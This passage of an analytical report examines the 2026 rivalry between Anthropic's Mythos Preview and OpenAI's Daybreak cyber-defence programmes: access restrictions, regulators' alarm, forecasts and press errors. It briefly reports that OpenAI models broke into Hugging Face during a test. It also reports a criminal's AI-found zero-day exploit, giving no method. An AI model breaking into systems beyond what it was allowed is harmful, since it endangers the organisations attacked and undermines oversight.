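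Critics also found OpenAI's behaviour inconsistent. On April 30, soon after mocking Anthropic's restrictions, Altman announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go first to "critical cyber defenders". AIChief's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, compared the two companies' restrictions.

OpenAI has a decent defence against the charge of hypocrisy. It wrote on April 14 that models trained to be more permissive needed tighter limits, and Altman said on the podcast that some very dangerous models would require a different kind of release, although OpenAI would lean towards broader releases. On May 7, OpenAI added that a small group of partners would help it learn where the safeguards needed work, and that it expected to widen access as its checks improved. The general public could still buy GPT-5.5, but not Mythos Preview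 in any form.

The restriction undercuts the claim that it is wrong to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", because OpenAI decided who counted as a critical defender, just as Anthropic decided whose software was critical. OpenAI could answer that a company decides less when it publishes rules and lets everyone apply than when it chooses the participants itself. That distinction holds for the ordinary level of Trusted Access, which depended largely on an ID check. It nearly disappears for GPT-5.5-Cyber, because OpenAI published no test that applicants could use to tell whether they would qualify.

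Altman also used some salesmanship when he introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber as "a frontier cybersecurity model", although OpenAI did not intend the preview to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

Anthropic was less direct in its criticism of OpenAI. Neither its April nor its June announcement mentions Trusted Access. It came closest to publicly judging OpenAI in June, when it said that, as far as it knew, every other developer also lacked adequate safeguards, which by implication included OpenAI. Amodei hinted at a similar view in his interview when he said he wanted trustworthy companies to agree on standards and press the others to follow. Altman evidently felt that the criticism went further. While discussing a recent attack on his home in the podcast, he complained that the way Anthropic talked about OpenAI did not help.

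### The forecast of June 2

Anthropic predicted on June 2 that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. That forecast period runs from December 2, 2026 to June 2, 2027. Cybersecitalia's *OpenAI prepara GPT-5.5 Cyber, la Casa Bianca frena Anthropic su Mythos* reports that Amodei had given the same range about a month earlier for open-source developers, particularly in China. Counted from then, the period began around early November.

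By August, well ahead of the forecast, OpenAI's widely available GPT-5.6 Sol was within a point of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test on which Mythos Preview had been furthest ahead in May. On June 30, four weeks after the forecast, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reported that a new Chinese model rivalled Mythos at finding vulnerabilities and that the US government was concerned. But Mythos Preview's advantage had been least clear in finding vulnerabilities, so this did not show that the Chinese model could write comparable exploits.

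Epoch AI's trend line offers another check on Anthropic's forecast. It reaches Mythos Preview's level in early November 2026, so companies a few months behind the leaders would get there in the first half of 2027, within Anthropic's forecast period. As of early December, the forecast looks sound, and if anything it underestimated how quickly the nearest rival would catch up. It is harder to tell whether "many" companies have already reached that level, partly because Anthropic never defined "Mythos-class" by a test score. The warning about missing safeguards did not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released with filters and trained refusals.

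If Anthropic was right, it opened Mythos models to most security professionals only about two months before rival models might become common.

### Alarm among finance ministers and central banks

US officials were worried before the public had heard of Glasswing. In the week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. aicentral's *The Zero-Day Monster* reports that they discussed how to respond if AI models gave attackers the advantage.

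On April 7, the day of the launch, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. Bloomberg's sources said the two wanted to make sure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Each bank was large enough that its failure could endanger the wider financial system. Most of the executives were already in Washington for other meetings, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*.

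The concern spread quickly to other countries. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on April 10. On April 14, Bailey said at Columbia University in New York that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for threats to the financial system.

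That week finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They had expected to talk about war in the Middle East, government debt and private lending, but Mythos dominated the discussions, according to The Irish Times. Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head, spoke of "immense risks" in cybersecurity. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic a responsible company but said that no existing system of governance could deal with such models. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said his agency was still working out its response but had already been hiring security specialists.

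Banks worry regulators more than most businesses do because banks depend on one another. If an attack stops one bank from making payments, other banks do not receive money they were counting on and may be unable to make their own payments. Bailey made this point in May when he argued that no country could solve the problem by protecting only its own banks.

On April 23 the Bank of England and UK Finance, a banking trade body, urged banks and insurers to use AI to strengthen their defences (Davidson, 2026, *BoE Pushes Banks To Combat Anthropic Mythos-Type AI Risk*). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same day, so British banks could follow the advice with a strong model even without access to Mythos Preview.

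Bailey also asked Anthropic to brief members of the Financial Stability Board on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences, and Anthropic agreed. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) describes this and a joint statement of May 15, in which the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British Treasury warned that the best AI models were already better at hacking than a skilled professional, and worked faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. Bailey later raised the danger to financial stability again in a letter to the G20 group of large economies, according to Insurance Business' *Bank of England chief warns AI cyber risk threatens financial stability*.

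By June, security agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had also warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. They called for a response from whole organisations and the whole of society, not just security departments (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*).

### Warnings, evidence and the reaction to GPT-5.5

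Nearly all these statements were about what might happen. Lagarde's warning was about what could happen if the model fell into the wrong hands. Bloomberg noted that none of the flaws in Anthropic's published examples was specific to a financial institution. The closest example was a browser exploit that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

Many of the people who were alarmed also had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own account. European regulators complained in April that they could not judge the threat because most of them had not been able to test the model. A European banking executive said the threat was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was "too early to know". By late May, some security experts had told Reuters that fears of unlimited hacking with Mythos were overstated.

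People with access to the model had somewhat better evidence. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorganChase, said it showed many vulnerabilities that needed fixing. This was evidence that banks were exposed, which is a good reason for a regulator to act before an attack, but none of these officials cited any attack on a bank using Mythos Preview. Investors also reacted to Anthropic's announcement. Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, SentinelOne and Tenable fell by between 5 and 11 percent afterward, according to aicentral, although two of the five companies were Anthropic's launch partners.

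GPT-5.5 does not seem to have prompted a comparable round of emergency meetings, probably partly because officials had already begun to prepare for a whole class of models. Bessent and Powell had warned about systems similar to Mythos, and the British statement of May 15 referred to frontier models in general, which by then included GPT-5.5. The companies' language probably mattered too. Anthropic had told governments that the consequences for economies and national security could be severe, while OpenAI presented GPT-5.5 as a better general-purpose model with suitable safeguards.

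The contrast was sharpest in June. Anthropic was under export controls when OpenAI released its more capable GPT-5.5-Cyber on June 22. The new model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found it unclear why the government had let OpenAI go ahead, and neither the White House nor OpenAI responded to its questions. CyberGym had become too easy to separate the best models, so the scores do not prove that the two were equally dangerous, but they give no reason to treat OpenAI's model as clearly safer. Anthropic's dispute with the administration over military uses of AI also makes it hard to assume that the reasons for the different treatment were purely technical. Bailey had said in May that he could not explain why the process differed between companies.

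The difference narrowed four days later, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, which gave officials an actual intrusion to consider. Investment International reports that a Daily Mail article used the incident to argue that the Bank of England had weaker defences than Hugging Face. Bailey rejected that claim in an open letter, but agreed that the incident was serious and called for closer international cooperation on the risks advanced AI poses to finance.

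## How the press cast Daybreak as a response to Mythos

Most reporters who covered Daybreak's launch on May 11 presented it as OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos or Project Glasswing. The two programmes do compete, but OpenAI had started most of what went into Daybreak before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the coverage contains very little evidence about OpenAI's motives. Mythos may still have influenced when and how OpenAI presented Daybreak.

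### The coverage of May 11 to 13

Engadget used "response" in its headline and called Daybreak "clearly the company's competitor" to Glasswing. Other outlets used "answer", including MacRumors in *OpenAI's New Daybreak Platform Uses GPT-5.5 to Find Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), Gizmodo in *‘Daybreak’: OpenAI’s Answer to Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Has Arrived* and The Verge in *OpenAI just released its answer to Claude Mythos* (Bonifield, 2026).

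The most combative article was Collins's *OpenAI reveals Daybreak, its attempt to topple Anthropic Mythos* in TechRadar, which described a potential arms race between the two companies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026), the launch put OpenAI directly up against Mythos. CyberScoop's headline presented Daybreak more broadly as an answer to "the AI arms race in cybersecurity", but its article also said OpenAI was taking "direct aim" at Mythos. In France, Imperatrice's *Face à Claude Mythos d’Anthropic, OpenAI tente de s'imposer* (2026) described OpenAI as joining the race a few weeks after Anthropic.

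These outlets offered different kinds of support for the link.

| Outlet | What it offered as support |
|---|---|
| Engadget | Daybreak resembles Glasswing |
| MacRumors | Both programmes help technology companies find flaws |
| The Verge (Bonifield) | Daybreak came just over a month after Mythos, and OpenAI had lacked a similar product |
| Gizmodo | Daybreak resembles Glasswing, and Axios had reported on an OpenAI security product two days after Glasswing's launch |
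| TechRadar (Collins) | Both aim to find and patch serious flaws |
| The Next Web | The companies differ on access and purpose, and OpenAI needed something to offer business customers |
| CyberScoop | The companies differ on access and had competed in security for months |

Two products that resemble each other probably compete, but the resemblance is poor evidence that one caused the other. Any company with a model that is good at finding security flaws would probably offer it to defenders, even if no rival had done so first.

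Neither company confirmed the press's account of Daybreak as a response to Mythos. CyberScoop asked OpenAI for further comment and got no reply. The articles by CyberScoop, Engadget, MacRumors, Bonifield, Gizmodo and The Next Web don't quote anyone at Anthropic about Daybreak. OpenAI's launch page does not mention Anthropic, Mythos or Glasswing. In the post on X that many reporters quoted, Sam Altman wrote only that AI was "about to get super good at cybersecurity" and that OpenAI wanted to help as many companies as possible.

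OpenAI's silence about Anthropic is weak evidence of whether Daybreak was a response to Mythos, since companies often avoid naming a rival when they launch a product. Gizmodo half-jokingly suggested that OpenAI had left the word "project" off the page to discourage comparisons with Project Glasswing. But the omission isn't evidence of imitation if using the word would also have been taken as evidence of it.

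Wire reporters were more restrained. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, Reuters' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival's announcement of AI model* (Babu, 2026) reported the order of events without saying that one had led to the other. On the day Daybreak launched, MT Newswires' *OpenAI to Grant EU Regulators Access to Latest AI Model* (2026) instead compared the companies' positions in the EU, where OpenAI was discussing access with the European Commission and Anthropic had not yet released Mythos.

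Some of the outlets that reported the rivalry were repeating others, so the number of outlets adds little to the evidence. MobileSyrup, for example, wrote that Daybreak "looks to be" a competitor to Glasswing and credited Engadget for its figure on Firefox.

### Earlier answers to Mythos

By May 11 the press had already described an OpenAI product as a response to Mythos at least twice. The first instance followed an Axios report on April 9, two days after Glasswing's launch, that OpenAI was finalising a security product for a small set of partners. The Week's *OpenAI plans rival to Anthropic's 'dangerous' new AI model 'Mythos'* (2026) described the product as a new model intended to compete with Anthropic.

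Axios had at first described a new model too. The Decoder's *OpenAI is building a cybersecurity product for a select group of companies* reports that Axios then issued a correction saying the limited release applied to a product OpenAI would distribute through Trusted Access for Cyber, not to its upcoming general model, known as "Spud".

The product was apparently GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on April 14. Axios noted that day that it had reported on the product first. If GPT-5.4-Cyber was the product, the report that Gizmodo later used to link Daybreak to Glasswing was not about Daybreak, which OpenAI released almost four weeks later.

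The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.4-Cyber appeared to be "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos", adding that he had missed the February launch of Trusted Access. TechRadar called the model a rival to Mythos. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Counters Anthropic’s Mythos With GPT-5.4-Cyber Launch* presents the model as a response in its title. The heise online article *After Anthropic Mythos* reported only that OpenAI's announcement came a week after Anthropic's.

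On May 7, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* presented GPT-5.5-Cyber as a competitor to Mythos. It had better evidence than most of the later stories about Daybreak, citing AISI's test results and an unnamed source who considered the two models roughly equal. This evidence is about what the models could do and does not show why OpenAI built its own.

Reporters were already treating the two companies as rivals in security before Mythos. In March, Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* pointed out that OpenAI had introduced Codex Security a few weeks after Anthropic unveiled a similar tool, Claude Code Security. That order is not evidence that OpenAI was copying Anthropic, because OpenAI had been testing an earlier version of its tool, Aardvark, with a small group of customers since 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI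 unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026).

### Whether OpenAI created Daybreak because of Mythos

OpenAI had begun work on its models, its code scanner and its vetting scheme before April 7, so Mythos cannot have been its main reason for creating Daybreak, unless "Daybreak" refers to little more than the name.

Trusted Access began on February 5, two months before Glasswing, and already had the outline of Daybreak's access levels. OpenAI said in its April post that the February scheme combined identity checks for individuals with more permissive models for a limited set of organisations.

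Codex Security followed on March 6. It could already examine a company's code, test suspected flaws in an isolated environment, write exploits to confirm them and propose fixes. Those functions were most of what Daybreak's customers got from the tool in May. On April 9, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI was already preparing to release Spud, the model Axios identified as GPT-5.5. Two days was too short a time to train such a model in response.

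OpenAI might have heard about Mythos Preview before the public did. By April 7, Anthropic's partners had been testing it for several weeks, and some of them also worked with OpenAI. But according to Amodei, the model was only ready in February, so it could not have prompted a tool that OpenAI was testing in 2025, and it is unlikely to have prompted a vetting scheme that started on February 5.

Without Mythos, OpenAI would very probably still have had a strong public model, a way to vet defenders and a code scanner by May, but it might not have put them under one name or promoted them as hard.

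### Whether Mythos affected the timing and packaging

It is more plausible that Mythos influenced how OpenAI launched Daybreak, though the dates are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Daybreak came 34 days after Glasswing, but OpenAI's earlier security launches, on February 5, March 6 and April 14, were 29 and 39 days apart. At that pace, OpenAI would probably have announced something within about five weeks of Glasswing anyway.

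The launch of GPT-5.4-Cyber seven days after Glasswing is somewhat more suggestive of a response. At OpenAI's usual pace, an announcement would fall in that week by chance about one time in five. OpenAI may have hurried the last steps, but it was already finalising the product on April 9, so the announcement may have been due around then anyway.

OpenAI's language is better evidence. In April, a week after Anthropic chose its first partners, OpenAI complained that nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In a cybersecurity plan that month, it also rejected an approach in which advanced capabilities are "confined to a small number of selected organizations". Glasswing fits that description, and it is hard to think of another programme OpenAI might have meant.

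Gizmodo reported that Daybreak's launch page opened with two buttons, one for requesting a scan and one for contacting the sales team, and that the request form was short and simple. The reporter found this refreshing after the secrecy and frightened governments that had surrounded Glasswing.

The contrast in access also made news in Europe the same day. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model*, reported that OpenAI had promised the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, the restricted version. The following day, Schaefer (2026) warned in The Parliament Magazine, in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, that Europe could become more exposed to attack and more dependent on American companies.

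OpenAI may have planned the offer and the Daybreak launch to reinforce each other, or the timing may have been a coincidence. Either way, OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to present itself as the open alternative while Anthropic was in the news for restricting access. OpenAI had believed in verified access since at least February, but after Mythos it could contrast that approach with Anthropic's. This is the most likely way Mythos affected Daybreak, though the evidence is circumstantial.

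### Whether Daybreak competes with Glasswing

Daybreak and Glasswing compete. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted large technology firms and security vendors to use their models, though some vendors, such as Cisco, used both.

Most other companies, though, could not choose between the two in May. A hospital could ask OpenAI to scan its code, but it could not join Glasswing by filling in a form. On June 2 the research firm Gartner held a session for security managers titled *OpenAI Daybreak vs. Anthropic Mythos* (2026), though most such managers could not have bought Mythos Preview.

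A hospital comparing the two companies that month would have done better to compare Codex Security with Claude Security, Anthropic's own code scanner. Engadget, MacRumors, Bonifield, Gizmodo, The Next Web and CyberScoop all left Claude Security out of their launch stories. It got much less attention than Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's sales team was more likely to compete against it.

The Next Web was right that OpenAI wanted a better reputation among business customers. It argued that Anthropic's lead in security consisted as much of press coverage and briefings for central banks as of products. It also said Daybreak might only move spending from one AI company to another, and suggested watching whether the launch partners had results by their next quarterly earnings.

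### Errors that spread

Several outlets mistakenly described Daybreak as a model. ABP Live's Hindi report *Claude Mythos से पहले ही डरी बैठी है दुनिया* announced a new model called Daybreak. Rajan (2026), summarising a Financial Express article for the news app Inshorts, called Daybreak an initiative in one sentence and an AI model in the next. OpenAI's slogan, "Frontier AI for cyber defenders", may have contributed to the mistake. By the autumn OpenAI was calling Daybreak a "governed cyber defense stack", which made it clearer that Daybreak was not a model.

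Bonifield understood that Daybreak used several models but mistakenly wrote that Glasswing did too. Glasswing was built around one model, Mythos Preview, a point ABP Live got right.

MacRumors and The Next Web made a subtler mistake by counting three models in Daybreak. OpenAI listed three levels of access, two of which used the same model. CyberScoop also called the Cyber version the "highest-capability tier", although the May preview was mainly more permissive rather than more capable. Readers who thought the levels were three increasingly powerful models would have greatly overestimated how much capability OpenAI was withholding from the public.

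Press reports often wrongly described Mythos as a specialised security model, whereas Anthropic describes it as general-purpose. Bonifield called it "security-focused", CyberScoop called it "cybersecurity-focused", and The Decoder wrote in April that it specialised in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The Week, although it wrote of a dangerous rival, correctly introduced Mythos as the newest and most intelligent Claude model.

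This error makes the two companies' products look more alike than they were. OpenAI trained versions of its general models for security work, whereas Mythos Preview's hacking skill came with general improvements in the model's abilities. Gizmodo quoted a passage from Anthropic's system card showing that Anthropic decided to withhold the model after its abilities increased. A reader who believes Mythos was a specialised security tool might wrongly conclude that other companies could avoid the danger by not building one.

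The third error was crediting vulnerability fixes to the wrong OpenAI product. MacRumors wrote on May 11 that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.4-Cyber had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 vulnerabilities. iLounge's *Daybreak Can Identify Vulnerabilities in Softwares* made the same claim. OpenAI had credited those fixes to Codex Security, as the blog monkfrom.earth reported.

The dates alone should have raised doubts. OpenAI published the figure on April 14, in the post that introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, so the model would have had to account for thousands of fixes when it was only just reaching its first users. The mistake also happened to support the rivalry story, because it credited OpenAI's supposed answer to Mythos with the record of a tool that OpenAI had launched a month before Glasswing.

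Bonifield's claim that OpenAI had lacked a security product like Anthropic's has a similar problem. The same article says that Codex Security had launched in March, so OpenAI already had a security product, though no programme as prominent as Glasswing.

### What the rivalry story left out

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had announced Trusted Access before Glasswing and had since expanded it to thousands of users. In *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*, Turner (2026) described Daybreak as an extension of that programme. Both facts weaken the account that OpenAI was hurrying to catch up.

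CyberScoop also asked people outside the two companies what finding flaws would achieve. Doug Merritt, who runs the cloud security company Aviatrix, argued that the damage from a break-in depends less on how quickly defenders find a vulnerability than on how far an intruder can move before anyone notices. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps made a similar point about the routes from a first foothold to critical systems. Both men work for companies that sell this kind of protection, but their point is sound. If a criminal uses the photo flaw to take over a website's server, a patch comes too late for that server, and the further damage depends on whether the server can reach the customer database.

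The press's comparison of the two defensive programmes also largely left out attackers. The Next Web reported that on the day Daybreak launched, Google disclosed the first documented case of a criminal using an AI model to find a zero-day and turn it into a working exploit. The exploit could bypass two-factor authentication in a widely used administration tool, and Google caught it before the criminals could deploy it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts Daybreak to Counter Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that, according to a Google spokesperson, the attackers had not used Mythos. Criminals were therefore already getting useful help from some other model.

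*OpenAI Didn’t Wait*, a post by the technology consultancy CGNet, argued that Microsoft had become a third competitor alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's MDASH, which combines several models and more than 100 specialised AI agents, had just beaten Mythos on CyberGym, though that benchmark no longer separated the best systems well. Microsoft planned to offer customers a preview of MDASH in June, although it was also a partner in Glasswing.
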